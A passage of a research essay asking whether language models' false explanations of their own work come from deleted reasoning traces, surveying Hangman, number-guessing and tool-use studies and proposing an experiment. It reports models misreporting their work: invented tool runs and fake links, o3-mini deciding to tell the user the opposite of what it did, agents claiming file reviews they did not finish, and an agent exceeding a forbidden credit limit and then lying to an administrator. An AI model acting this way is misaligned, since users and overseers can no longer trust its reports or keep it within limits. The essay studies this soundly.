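Dropped traces don't explain one turn. When the user asked whether the object was a building, o4-mini chose the Empire State Building and decided to answer yes, according to the summary of its reasoning, but it answered no. That reasoning came from the same turn, so it hadn't been dropped. Perhaps o4-mini departed from its own reasoning, as Daniel Johnson thought o3 sometimes did. Or perhaps the summary was wrong, in which case the paperclip is doubtful evidence too. The evidence from the two different endings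 doesn't depend on the summaries.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) described this behaviour before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. It argued that a chat model playing Twenty Questions never commits to a single object. In effect, every object that fits the answers so far remains possible, and each new answer narrows the set. The paper also noted that a model could record a specific object in a monologue hidden from the user. A reasoning model has such a monologue, but once the software deletes it, any object that fits the earlier answers is possible again.

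### A puzzle solved "in my head"

Twenty Questions tests whether a model can keep to an earlier choice. In another chat from the same forum thread, the user asks o4-mini directly how it reached an answer. The user had asked which villager would be left if twenty stood in a circle and repeatedly counted to seven, with the seventh person stepping out each time. They wanted a single number, and o4-mini correctly answered 3.

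The user then asked o4-mini whether the answer had popped into its mind or had taken several steps. It replied that it had recognised the puzzle as the Josephus problem and had applied the recurrence "or a quick mental simulation" of the villagers leaving. The recurrence finds the survivor's place in a circle of two people, then three, and so on up to 20. When the user asked whether it had done this explicitly or in its head, o4-mini said it had applied the formula mentally, without writing out each elimination.

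This is fully a process question, because the visible conversation contains only the puzzle and the number 3. The account may still be partly true, since the recurrence is the textbook method and o4-mini may well have used it. But if the trace was gone, the account can't be based on a record of that reasoning.

The wording also suggests a reconstruction. The "or" in the first reply joins two different methods, and a model that could read its trace could have named the one it used. In the second reply, o4-mini drops the simulation and states as fact that it used the formula, although the user had said nothing to show which method was right. The claim that it did the work mentally is also doubtful. If o4-mini did work through the recurrence before answering, it probably wrote the steps in its trace, where the user couldn't see them.

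The forum user gave the same puzzle to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then asked it to repeat word for word what it had written for round 17. R1 did so accurately, but it had put the whole simulation in its visible answer, so the chat doesn't show whether its hidden reasoning carries over from one turn to the next.

### Ten copies of the same conversation

The result of a single game could be due to luck or an odd choice of questions. A more controlled test is to ask the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then copy the conversation ten times and ask about a different number in each copy ("Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on). A model with a number in mind would say yes in exactly one copy.

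The test also works with probabilities. Let P(i) be the probability that a player picks the number i. An honest player says yes to "Is it i?" only after picking i, so the probability of a yes to that question is also P(i). The ten probabilities therefore satisfy

P(1) + P(2) + … + P(10) = 1.

The sum should be about 1 even if the player picks 7 most of the time. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran the test on 17 models and asked each of the ten questions 200 times. Seven of the models never said yes in 2,000 questions, so their sum was zero. o4-mini scored 0.03, or six yeses, where a player with a number in mind would have given about 200. DeepSeek-R1 came closer, at 0.64.

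Huang and colleagues suggest that the models judge how likely a guess is to be right. Each guess has a one in ten chance, so "no" is the safer answer each time, but all ten "no" answers can't be true. In the previous section's terms, the model gives the most likely account each time it has to describe a choice it can't see.

However, a model can have a sum near one without remembering a number. A model that picked a new number at every question, regardless of the number asked about, would also score one. So would a model that always said yes to 7 and no to everything else. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with the range 1 to 10, but this was a coincidence, since its sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

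In this experiment, Huang and colleagues wrote the reply "I've thought of an integer" themselves and inserted it into the conversation, so the models never picked a number. This makes little difference for a system that drops reasoning, since the model would receive the same kind of text at the second turn. But it means the test has no condition in which the model keeps its reasoning. The failure also doesn't require a reasoning model, since two of the three versions of GPT-4o scored zero.

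A number trick in the same study shows how good a reconstruction can be. The model has to think of four numbers, duplicate the list, move some numbers around, set one aside and discard others. If it follows the steps correctly, the last number left always equals the one it set aside. It then has to name the last number and say whether it remembers the one it set aside. The researchers again scripted all the earlier replies, so the model had not chosen any numbers before the final question. DeepSeek-R1 gave two matching numbers in all 150 trials, o3-mini in 145 and o4-mini in 54. The successful models could choose four numbers and work through the whole trick in their current trace. To a user, the matching answers would look like perfect memory.

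Inconsistent answers can also mislead, because a model may contradict itself even when it has the secret. In another of the study's games, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of known objects. It got through only 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. When the researchers told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, that figure rose only to 27.5%, so a missing secret alone can't explain most of its failures.

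### Does the choice drift, or was there none?

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, asked models to pick one of ten numbers or ten named things and then answer another model's yes/no questions. After every turn, the researchers asked the model which item it had picked, but only in a copy of the conversation, so the question never appeared in the main game. In the number game, GPT-4o changed its answer in 43% of turns. With every model, nearly every game had at least one change.

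Reasoning didn't reliably help. With reasoning, changes in the number game rose from 17% to 29% of turns for Seed-1.6 and from 38% to 54% for DeepSeek-v3.1, but fell from 100% to 71% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues suspect that the reasoning versions overthink an easy task. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers could turn off random sampling for the ordinary versions but not for some of the reasoning ones.

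The researchers describe these changes as drift in the model's internal belief about its target. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the side question is itself new text, so the reply shows only what the model favours after reading it. A changed answer needn't mean a changed belief, because the model may not have held one earlier.

Shkolnikov supports this with a thought experiment. Many copies of a model play the same guessing game with random sampling turned off, so every copy produces the same text. The experimenter turns sampling back on only for the last question, which asks for the secret number. One copy may then output 7 and another 3. The copies were in identical states up to that question, so none could have held a number of its own.

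This argument is convincing for a model that writes no trace, or for one whose trace is gone. But when a reasoning model writes "my number is 7" in its trace, it has made a choice that anyone with access to the trace can check. Researchers should therefore use the games to compare a model that can still read that line with one that can't.

### Hangman with and without the trace

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, using the two gpt-oss models and two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. In one game, the model hosts Hangman and the player guesses letters. In the other, it plays a patient with a hidden illness while a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers split the game into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret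 was a particular candidate. The candidates were the revealed answer and alternatives that also fitted everything said so far.

A model passed a game if it said yes to the answer it had revealed, said no to the alternatives and had not already given the secret away. The table shows the share of 50 games each model passed. In the last column, a short private note that the model could read at each turn replaced the traces.

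| Game | Model | Traces dropped | Traces retained | Private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman | gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| Hangman | gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Hangman | Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Hangman | Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |
| Illness | gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| Illness | gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Illness | Qwen3-32B | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Illness | Qwen3-235B | 14% | 82% | 56% |

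Retaining the traces raised the pass rate by at least 64 percentage points in six of the eight rows. This is much stronger evidence than Transluce's comparison between the o-series and the GPT series, because here each model is compared with itself. Even gpt-oss could use its old traces, although OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove them.

The models with and without traces also received different instructions. The researchers told the model with traces that its earlier reasoning was available and that it should use it, but told the model without traces only to be a helpful assistant. The added instruction may account for some of the gain, though it could hardly have helped a model with no traces to consult. Smaller differences in the table mean little. In a repeat of the Hangman test, with the game split after two, four, six or eight turns, gpt-oss-120b passed at least 94% of games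 with its traces, compared with 82% the first time, and 8% to 18% without them.

Qwen3-32B barely improved in the illness game. Baldelli and colleagues report that it had a strong tendency to reveal the condition, which counts as a failure, and better memory doesn't prevent that.

The models failed in different ways. gpt-oss-20b usually denied every candidate, much as most models did in the number test. In Hangman, gpt-oss-120b more often said yes to several words. The questions required a yes or a no, so no model could have admitted that it had no word. The low scores in the third column therefore show that the models couldn't recover their choice, but not that they would have hidden this from a user who let them answer freely.

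### What to write down

The private note worked because it contained the model's own choice. After each reply, a model rewrote the note in a further call, using the conversation, the current trace and the old note. One note from a Hangman game recorded the secret word, "puzzle", the guessed letters and the lives left. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth as long as the retained traces.

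The models did worse when they could choose when to update the note than when the software updated it after every turn. Qwen3-32B's pass rate on Hangman games fell from 92% to 12%, and the larger Qwen3 model's fell from 100% to 78%.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems for chat models, including Mem0 and MemoryOS. None passed more than 14% of Hangman games with any model. The systems stored facts such as the user's guesses and the rules of the game, which were already in the conversation. They did not save the model's reasoning, which was the only place the secret word had appeared.

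*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) required the model to write its selected object in a labelled field of every reply, which stayed in the conversation. The researchers then split the game into separate branches and asked about one remaining object in each. Under ordinary rules, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B never denied all the objects, whereas denying every option was the typical failure in the number test. This measure doesn't catch a model that says yes to two objects.

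The denials came back when the instructions said the model would be shut down if it lost. Qwen3-235B then denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini in 27%, while GPT-4o still never did. The choice was written in the context in these games, so a missing record can't explain the denials.

### When the user asks for the truth

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played short games of Hangman with ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three claimed to have a word in mind, then told the user whether the word contained an A.

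Gemini's reasoning summaries show that it chose GALAXY in the first turn. In the second, it took the word to be JUNGLE and told the user that there was no A, though GALAXY has two. GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning for this game, so it may never have chosen a word.

The researchers then asked each model to be completely honest and say whether the word was written anywhere it could see. All three said it wasn't, and GPT-5.1 called its earlier claim role-play. The models could evidently tell that the record was missing, although none had said so when asked about the letter A. But the researchers had also asked them to admit that they did not have a word if they couldn't see one, so a model that simply agrees with the user would have given the same answer.

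Gemini's admission also included a new false account, that it had never checked the letter against one specific word, only against all the words that might fit the board. If the summary of its second turn is accurate, it had checked the A against JUNGLE. Gemini was right that it had no stored word, but it had access only to the visible game when it explained how it had been playing, and it seems to have made up a process that fit the game.

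### From games to ordinary questions

A hidden-choice game practically requires the model to pretend. The user asks it to claim a secret, so a reply such as "I've got my word" continues the game as much as it reports a fact. Someone who asks how a model calculated a figure in a budget isn't asking it to pretend. The model may be more likely to admit ignorance in that case, or it may still pretend. The Josephus chat is closer to the budget case, but it is one conversation with one model.

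The pass rates also don't measure how often users receive false accounts. The researchers designed these games so that the right answer depends on something missing from the visible text. In ordinary chats, people often ask about answers that already include the reasoning, and many never ask how the model reached its answer. So a model that fails 98% of Hangman games could still give mostly accurate explanations in daily use.

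Some ordinary uses do depend on a hidden choice. The illness game imitates a real exercise where a medical student practises diagnosis on a simulated patient. If the model drops its choice of illness after the first turn, the student may be questioning a patient whose condition changes to fit the latest answers. As in the two games with o4-mini, the transcript could still look consistent, so the student would have no reason to doubt the diagnosis revealed at the end.

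## Do models invent accounts when no reasoning has been dropped?

The Hangman tests show that a model can lose track of a choice once the software drops its reasoning trace. But they don't show that models invent explanations only when the context has a gap. If that were true, a model should give no false accounts when all its work is still in the context.

A first claim is a statement a model makes about its work in the same turn as the work, such as "I ran this in Python" at the end of an answer. A follow-up account comes in a later turn, usually because the user has asked about the first claim. The software removes a reasoning trace only after the turn has ended, so the model's reasoning about the task is still in the context when it makes a first claim. Dropped reasoning therefore can't contribute to false first claims, though it can contribute to false follow-up accounts.

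### Models with no hidden trace to lose

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two models without hidden reasoning in Transluce's comparison, also claimed to have run code, though less often than the o-series. Smaller open models do something similar within a single exchange. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that they could answer only with one particular tool, such as a request for the current time in Park Forest Village, but provided no tools. The only honest reply is that the model can't find out. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba, failed this test 34.8% of the time, typically by making up a tool and its output. Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, failed 62.5% of the time.

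The surrounding software sometimes contributes to fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 models in a setup where the model should request a tool, wait for the result and then write its final answer. Among the runs that ended in a wrong result, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model based on Llama 3.1. The rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 38.5%. The commercial models had 469 wrong runs without a tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written the request and the final answer in a single response. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run, so the tool never started and the user received the result the model had predicted. Switching from this setup to the model's built-in format for function calls raised the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-14B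 called tools from 61% to 93.5%.

### False claims with the trace in view

OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, describes a conversation in which the user had received a brownie recipe with a few references and asked for more references. The model's trace contains the line "Remember, the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones." o1-preview then gave the user twelve references with links and short descriptions. According to OpenAI, these references do not exist.

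Just before answering, o1-preview wrote that it couldn't retrieve any links, but it didn't tell the user. A missing record can't explain that omission, because the line was in the context when the model wrote its answer. The trace still doesn't quite prove a deliberate lie, since a model can reproduce a web address from its training without being able to look it up, and the first reference names a real baking website.

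Such cases were rare in OpenAI's check, which covered the traces and answers for 102,443 synthetic ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o flagged 389 (0.38%) as intentional hallucinations, meaning that the trace contained some evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong. Most involved requests for articles, books or websites that the model couldn't look up. OpenAI's (2024) system card for the full o1 model, released that December, gives a rate of 0.04%. Both numbers are rough, because OpenAI had validated the GPT-4o monitor only on a small set of examples, where it was 92% accurate.

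A harder test is to ask the process question in the same message as the task. Halstead and Westover did this with o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model of early 2025. They gave it a short program that finds the prime factors of 6,340,427 by trying one divisor after another, and told it to carry out the program exactly and then determine whether it had skipped any steps. The number is 1861 × 3407, so following the program exactly means trying every number from 2 to 1861 to find the first factor.

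o3-mini consistently failed to find any factors, yet it often assured the user that it hadn't skipped anything. In the clearest case, the summary of its reasoning shows it making a few quick checks and noticing that it had broken the instructions. It then resolved, in Halstead and Westover's description, to "say the opposite to the user". They picked this example because it was so blatant, and a summary can misrepresent the full trace. The false assurance doesn't depend on the summary, however, since a model that had really tried every divisor would have reached 1861.

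Halstead and Westover also compared o1-preview with o1 on five versions of the prompt, with about 30 attempts at each. In their table, o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed the program 61 times and o1 123 times. The percentages in their text are much lower than those counts imply, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Both models had their reasoning available when they made the claim.

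One objection is that the request was absurd, since no one expects a chat model to work through some 2,000 divisions by hand. Halstead and Westover themselves consider whether a model might take such a demand as an invitation to pretend.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve current models on tasks to which that objection doesn't apply. The models worked as agents, using tools over many steps to finish a job. Each had to review a set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and report how it had scoped the review. The tools worked, and the files fitted into every model's context.

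Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By that standard, the agent still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5%, it made no such claim but didn't mention the gap. Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as reviews that covered every file.

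Honest mistakes could explain some claims of full coverage, but not all of them. An agent might lose count over a long job, or it might hand some files to a subagent, a second copy that works separately, and trust that copy's report. But agents claimed full coverage after reading a small part of the material as well as after reading most of it. Claude Opus 5, which doesn't seem to use subagents unless a user asks for them, left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete, admitting this in 25 cases and claiming a full review in the other 36. Each time, the list of files it had opened was in its context.

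### What a missing trace cannot supply

Details such as o3's MacBook can't have come from a dropped trace, and dropping the trace didn't hide o3's lack of a code tool, which was evident from the context. But models seem to be much worse at noticing that something is absent than at repeating a message that reports the absence. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) found this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, using 1,024 tasks in which they forced the model to call a tool and made sure that the result was unusable. When the result carried an error status, none of the answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was, for instance, empty, corrupted or out of date, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. In those answers, the model either gave a value that the result couldn't support or declined, citing an invented policy or limitation.

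The information was missing under both statuses, which differed mainly in whether the text mentioned the failure. This gives some indirect support to Transluce's argument, because software that drops a trace also leaves no error message. It also suggests why o3 might overlook its lack of a code tool, since its input contained no explicit statement that it couldn't run code.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark for what models report after a tool fails, notes that a model may claim success even when it can see the failure. The zero rate in the first experiment may therefore depend on the tasks and on how plainly the error message describes the problem.

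### Rival causes

Transluce had already listed several causes that don't involve dropped traces. Later experiments make it easier to tell them apart.

Rewards for correct final answers could teach a model to bluff on any kind of task. In line with this, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on school maths problems, which involve no tools, and found that it invented tools more often as its maths improved. A second experiment is harder to explain by rewards alone. They trained two copies of the model on the same tool tasks with the same rewards, but required only one to write out its reasoning before acting. That copy failed the no-tool test 90.2% of the time after training, while the copy that acted directly failed 41.4% of the time, up from 34.8% before training.

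Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters most. But the copy that reasoned also learned the tasks much better, so it may have changed more during training. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other copy reached only 0.28. Switching reasoning on in a finished model had a much smaller effect, raising Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 5.1% to 8.8%. Still, these results offer another explanation for the gap between the o-series and the GPT models in Transluce's tests. Training a model to reason can increase invented tool use within a single request, when there is no earlier reasoning to drop.

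A model might also have learned in training to use tools that it lacks when people use it. This would explain why o3's claims mention real Python libraries and believable output. It also fits the 90.2% failure rate, since that model was trained with tools and then tested without them. But the maths training involved no tools and still raised the rate. The explanation fits the file-review agents even less well, because they made false claims about files they had the tools to open.

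Agreement with the user's assumptions is easiest to see in the factoring task. One version of the program included a comment implying that the number was prime. Halstead and Westover report that when they removed the comment, o3-mini still called the number prime but was much less likely to claim falsely that it had searched exhaustively. But for the other two models, the number of false claims rose slightly without the comment, from 12 to 15 for o1-preview and from 26 to 30 for o1. Agreement also can't explain the file reviews, where the instructions stated no view for the agent to echo, or o3's long defence of its prime number against a user who kept objecting.

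Halstead and Westover favour the explanation that models invent accounts because raters can't verify past actions. In part of the o-series' safety training, another model scored the answers without seeing the reasoning traces. A model that has skipped steps can redo the work, admit the shortcut or claim that it followed the instructions, and a grader that sees only the answer will tend to score the claim higher. The claim is most likely to help the score when the model is confident that its answer is right, because a wrong answer with a false assurance may score worse than an honest admission.

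The comparison between the two o1 models fits this explanation. According to Halstead and Westover, o1-preview had skipped this stage of reinforcement learning and o1 had not, although o1 may have had other extra training. The explanation is less convincing for the brownie links, because a rater could have exposed them by clicking, whereas nobody without the trace can tell which divisors a model tried.

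### How a first claim leads to a follow-up account

A false first claim stays in the conversation, and the model may have to make later statements consistent with it. In a hypothetical next turn of the o3-mini conversation, the user multiplies 1861 by 3407, gets 6,340,427 and asks what went wrong.

The context now contains the model's claim that it tested every divisor and the user's proof that 1861 is a factor. Both can be true only if the model made a mistake when it tested 1861, so an arithmetic slip is the natural explanation. If the user asks how that happened, the model might say that it misread a remainder, even though it never did the calculation.

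All of this can happen without a missing reasoning trace. A person who read only the visible conversation and believed the first claim would probably suggest the same slip, and a GPT model with no hidden reasoning might too. o3's explanations, a typing mistake and a clipboard glitch, follow the same pattern.

If the summary is accurate, o3-mini's reasoning trace recorded that it had skipped steps. A model that could reread the trace would have a reason to withdraw its false claim. Dropping the trace removes that evidence but leaves the claim in the conversation. However, o3-mini still had the evidence available when it first made the claim.

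Models also sometimes give false follow-up accounts despite good evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems. An agent had 100 credits of computing time, too few for its job, and was told not to change the limit. It raised a subagent's limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false reason for its success.

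The agent had made that change by editing a configuration. A record of such an edit normally stays in the context even when the reasoning behind it doesn't. If the record was still there, the reply was closer to a lie than to a confabulation. Apollo had strongly urged the model to pursue its goal, so the case shows what the model can do under pressure, but not how often it does it.

Coding assistants have produced similar accounts in practice. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues failures by these tools. In one, an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised change when it hadn't. In another, an agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes to shift the blame. Git, the program that records such changes, can show the real history with a single command, so the agent could have looked it up even if it remembered nothing.

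The table sorts the main cases by when the model made the statement and what it could then read.

| Case | When the model made the statement | What it could read at that point |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview's brownie links | First claim | Its trace, including the line about plausible links |
| o3-mini's assurance that it skipped no steps | First claim | Its trace of the calculation |
| An agent's claim to have reviewed every file | First claim | The record of which files it had opened |
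| The agent's denial that it exceeded its credits | Follow-up account | Probably the record of its own change |
| o3's story about SymPy | Follow-up account | The visible conversation, with no code tool and no call to one |
| o4-mini's account of the villager puzzle | Follow-up account | Only the puzzle and the answer, if the trace was gone |

Dropped reasoning can't explain the first three cases and probably explains little of the fourth. It may have made the SymPy story easier to maintain. The villager puzzle is the only one of the six cases where the model needed the trace to give a true account. It is also the mildest case, because the answer was correct and the method o4-mini named may have been too.

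## Would retaining the reasoning make explanations true?

To test this directly, researchers could ask the same model twice how it reached an answer, once with its earlier reasoning trace in the context and once without, and check both replies against the trace. No published study appears to have done this. The Hangman tests came closest, but in those the researchers asked about a secret word rather than how the model had reached an answer.

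### How to run the missing test

The researcher needs an open model, because vendors of hosted models show only summaries of the trace. The model answers a first question, and the software saves the trace, the answer and the log of any tool calls. The researcher copies the conversation, deletes the trace from one copy, and asks the same follow-up question, word for word, in both.

The follow-up questions must have answers that someone can look up. In the 17 × 24 example, the answer to "Which product did you work out first?" is in the trace, and the answer to "Did you run any code?" is in the tool log. Questions about tools serve as a control because the log stays in both copies. If deleting the trace produces more false claims about method but no more false claims about tools, missing information is the likely cause. If both increase equally, the shorter context has probably changed the model's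 behaviour in some other way.

The researcher scores each reply as true, false or an admission of ignorance. Counting only the true replies would not address the disputed question, as these hypothetical figures illustrate.

| Condition | True | False | Admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace retained | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Trace dropped, and the model invents accounts | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Trace dropped, and the model admits the gap | 40% | 20% | 40% |

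True accounts fall from 75% to 40% in both of the dropped conditions, but only the first of them would support Transluce's suggestion.

Some of the true accounts in the copy without the trace will be lucky guesses. To check whether the model reads its trace, the researcher could add a third copy with a substitute trace, in which the same model reached 408 by another method. If the model then describes the substituted method, it is reading the trace rather than guessing from habit. *Think or Remember* (2026) split AI agents' runs into continuations that kept or dropped earlier reasoning, and it also tried a similar swap. However, it measured cost and task scores, not explanations, and its code did not ensure that the substitute reasoning came from a different run.

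The test doesn't have to be large. If the true rates of false accounts are p₁ and p₂, the number of chats needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing a 30% rate from a 20% rate takes 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 chats per arm. Distinguishing 30% from 25% takes about 1,250 per arm.

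The formula assumes the two arms are independent, but the copies share a first turn and will often go right or wrong together. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a formula overstates the uncertainty in that case. Suppose 15% of chats produce a false account only without the trace and 5% only with it. The difference is still 10 points, but about 150 chats, each copied once, would be enough to detect it.

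A vendor could run the test on its own hosted models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, has a new model rewrite the last turn and labels the results automatically. OpenAI uses it to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, will misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. That comparison can't show the effect of retaining the reasoning, because the two models also differ in their training. But the same method could be used to generate replies to a process question with and without the earlier reasoning trace.

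### What could distort the result

The most serious problem is that the researcher may be testing a model under conditions it did not meet in training. OpenAI says it trained o3 and o4-mini to do their best in ordinary conversations without their earlier reasoning. If a researcher puts the old trace back, the model may ignore or misread it, and the test would underestimate what retention could do. Conversely, a model that always had its old traces in training has had no practice in noticing that one is missing, so it may invent more accounts than a model trained without them.

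Training two copies of one model, one with earlier traces and one without, would separate these effects. Each copy would then answer process questions with and without those traces available, making four groups. If retention helps only the copy trained with it, a vendor can't fix a model trained without traces just by turning retention on. Training two copies is expensive, so a cheaper test could take several models of each kind and check whether retention has the same effect in all of them.

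The way the software deletes a trace can also affect how much the model reasons later. *Think or Remember* reports that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output wrote a median of 380 tokens of reasoning per call when it could see its earlier reasoning. The median fell to one token when the history contained empty reasoning blocks, apparently because the model copied the pattern.

Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can make it reason more or less in later turns. According to *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of new reasoning per turn in a chat format when its earlier reasoning was deleted, but only about 3,600 when it was kept. In the same study's plain-text format, 87% of the model's turns had fewer than 20 characters of reasoning when its history contained only commands, compared with 13% when the history included the reasoning.

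So the copies may differ in how long the model thinks before it explains itself, as well as in what it can look up. A researcher should record the length of the new trace and check whether the difference in false accounts persists among replies with similar amounts of thinking. The copies should also get identical instructions, unlike in the Hangman tests, and whoever scores the replies shouldn't know which copy they came from.

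### What retention does to task success

Several groups have varied whether earlier reasoning traces stay in the context, but they measured task performance. The most thorough experiment is by Li and colleagues, who tested eight open models on a benchmark of tool-using conversations with two to eight turns. Typical tasks involve changing files or other data through a series of function calls, and an automatic checker tests whether the task succeeded. The researchers ran five models on 794 tasks and three on 200, with three runs per task in each condition. Reasoning from the current turn always stayed in the context.

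| Model | Success with earlier traces | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

For five of the eight models, deleting the traces changed success by about three points or less. R1-Distill-14B improved, though it failed nearly every task under both conditions. Baichuan-M2-32B almost stopped working. It completed one task in four calls with its traces, but without them it opened a folder and stopped. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since only one of the three models with 32 billion parameters collapsed. Li and colleagues suspect differences in training. If so, Baichuan may have collapsed more because the input format was unfamiliar than because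 it lost the information in the traces.

Developers' own reports mostly favour retention. OpenAI found that passing reasoning items back to the model raised its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, by about 3%. But those items were reasoning between tool calls within a single turn, not reasoning from earlier turns. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax reports "consistent gains" from carrying reasoning forward, especially on long search and programming tasks. But MiniMax seems to count each step between tool calls as a turn, so its comparison probably includes deletions within a single answer. It also designed its M2 models to see their old reasoning, so removing that reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions.

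The results for Qwen3-8B show that such findings are sensitive to the set-up. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that retention improved the multi-turn results of Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B by about 3–5% on the same family of tool tasks. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored half a point lower with retention, with a margin of error that excludes a gain of three points. The two results are compatible if the 3–5% is a relative gain, because 3% of a 34% success rate is only one point.

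Retention can also make ordinary conversation worse. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in social role-play, emotional support, persuasion and bargaining. With its earlier reasoning retained, the model's average results fell in all but bargaining, where they rose slightly. Anthropic states that retention doesn't harm the performance of its own models, and these results don't contradict that, since none involve Claude.

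Extra text can hurt partly because models rely too much on what they have already written. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed or shortened the visible answers in real conversations, but did not address reasoning traces. They tested four models and had GPT-5 judge the replies. Replacing each past answer with a one-sentence summary often gave better replies than keeping it in full, and keeping only the latest exchange often did about as well as keeping everything. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse. In one conversation, the user asked for a different clustering method, and the model caused a bug by reusing a setting from its earlier code. With the earlier answer removed, the model wrote correct code.

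Long histories can do much more damage. In the easiest dialogues of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models were 10–14% accurate from turn 21 to turn 100 when given the full dialogue, and 82–86% accurate when given a verified summary of the current state instead. Neither study deleted reasoning traces, but retaining them makes the history longer and keeps any mistakes they contain in the context.

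### Why success rates do not settle honesty

A model can do a task well without its earlier trace because it can redo the work. Li and colleagues describe a task that Qwen3-8B completed in six tool calls with its earlier traces and 410 without them. The checker records a success both times. But the model may not redo the work the same way, so an explanation of the original work based on the repeated work could still be false.

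The difference is clearest in Qwen3-32B. Deleting its earlier traces cut its pass rate in Hangman from 94% to 4% but made no measurable difference on the tool tasks. The tool tasks leave their results in the conversation, so the model can continue from them, whereas the Hangman word existed only in the trace. Asking a model how it reached an answer it didn't explain is more like Hangman, because the conversation doesn't contain the reasoning.

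Judges of quality can also prefer a false explanation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, GPT-5 judged whether a reply was clear, accurate and on topic, but it had no record of how the earlier answers were produced. The conversations also came from public collections, so the tested models had usually not written the earlier answers. If a user in one of those chats asked "How did you get that?", any explanation the tested model gave would be invented, and a plausible one could still win the comparison.

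### With the reason in view

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether follow-up explanations were true, but did not compare retained with dropped traces. The researchers asked three open models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then added to the model's trace a reason to omit that item, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue from there.

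Some of the planted reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme and had the model declare that it hated humans. The usual item had appeared in over 99% of the lists, but with a planted reason it appeared in only 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the type of reason. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The table shows how often the models gave the planted reason and presented it as their own.

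| Model | Plausible reason disclosed | Extreme reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

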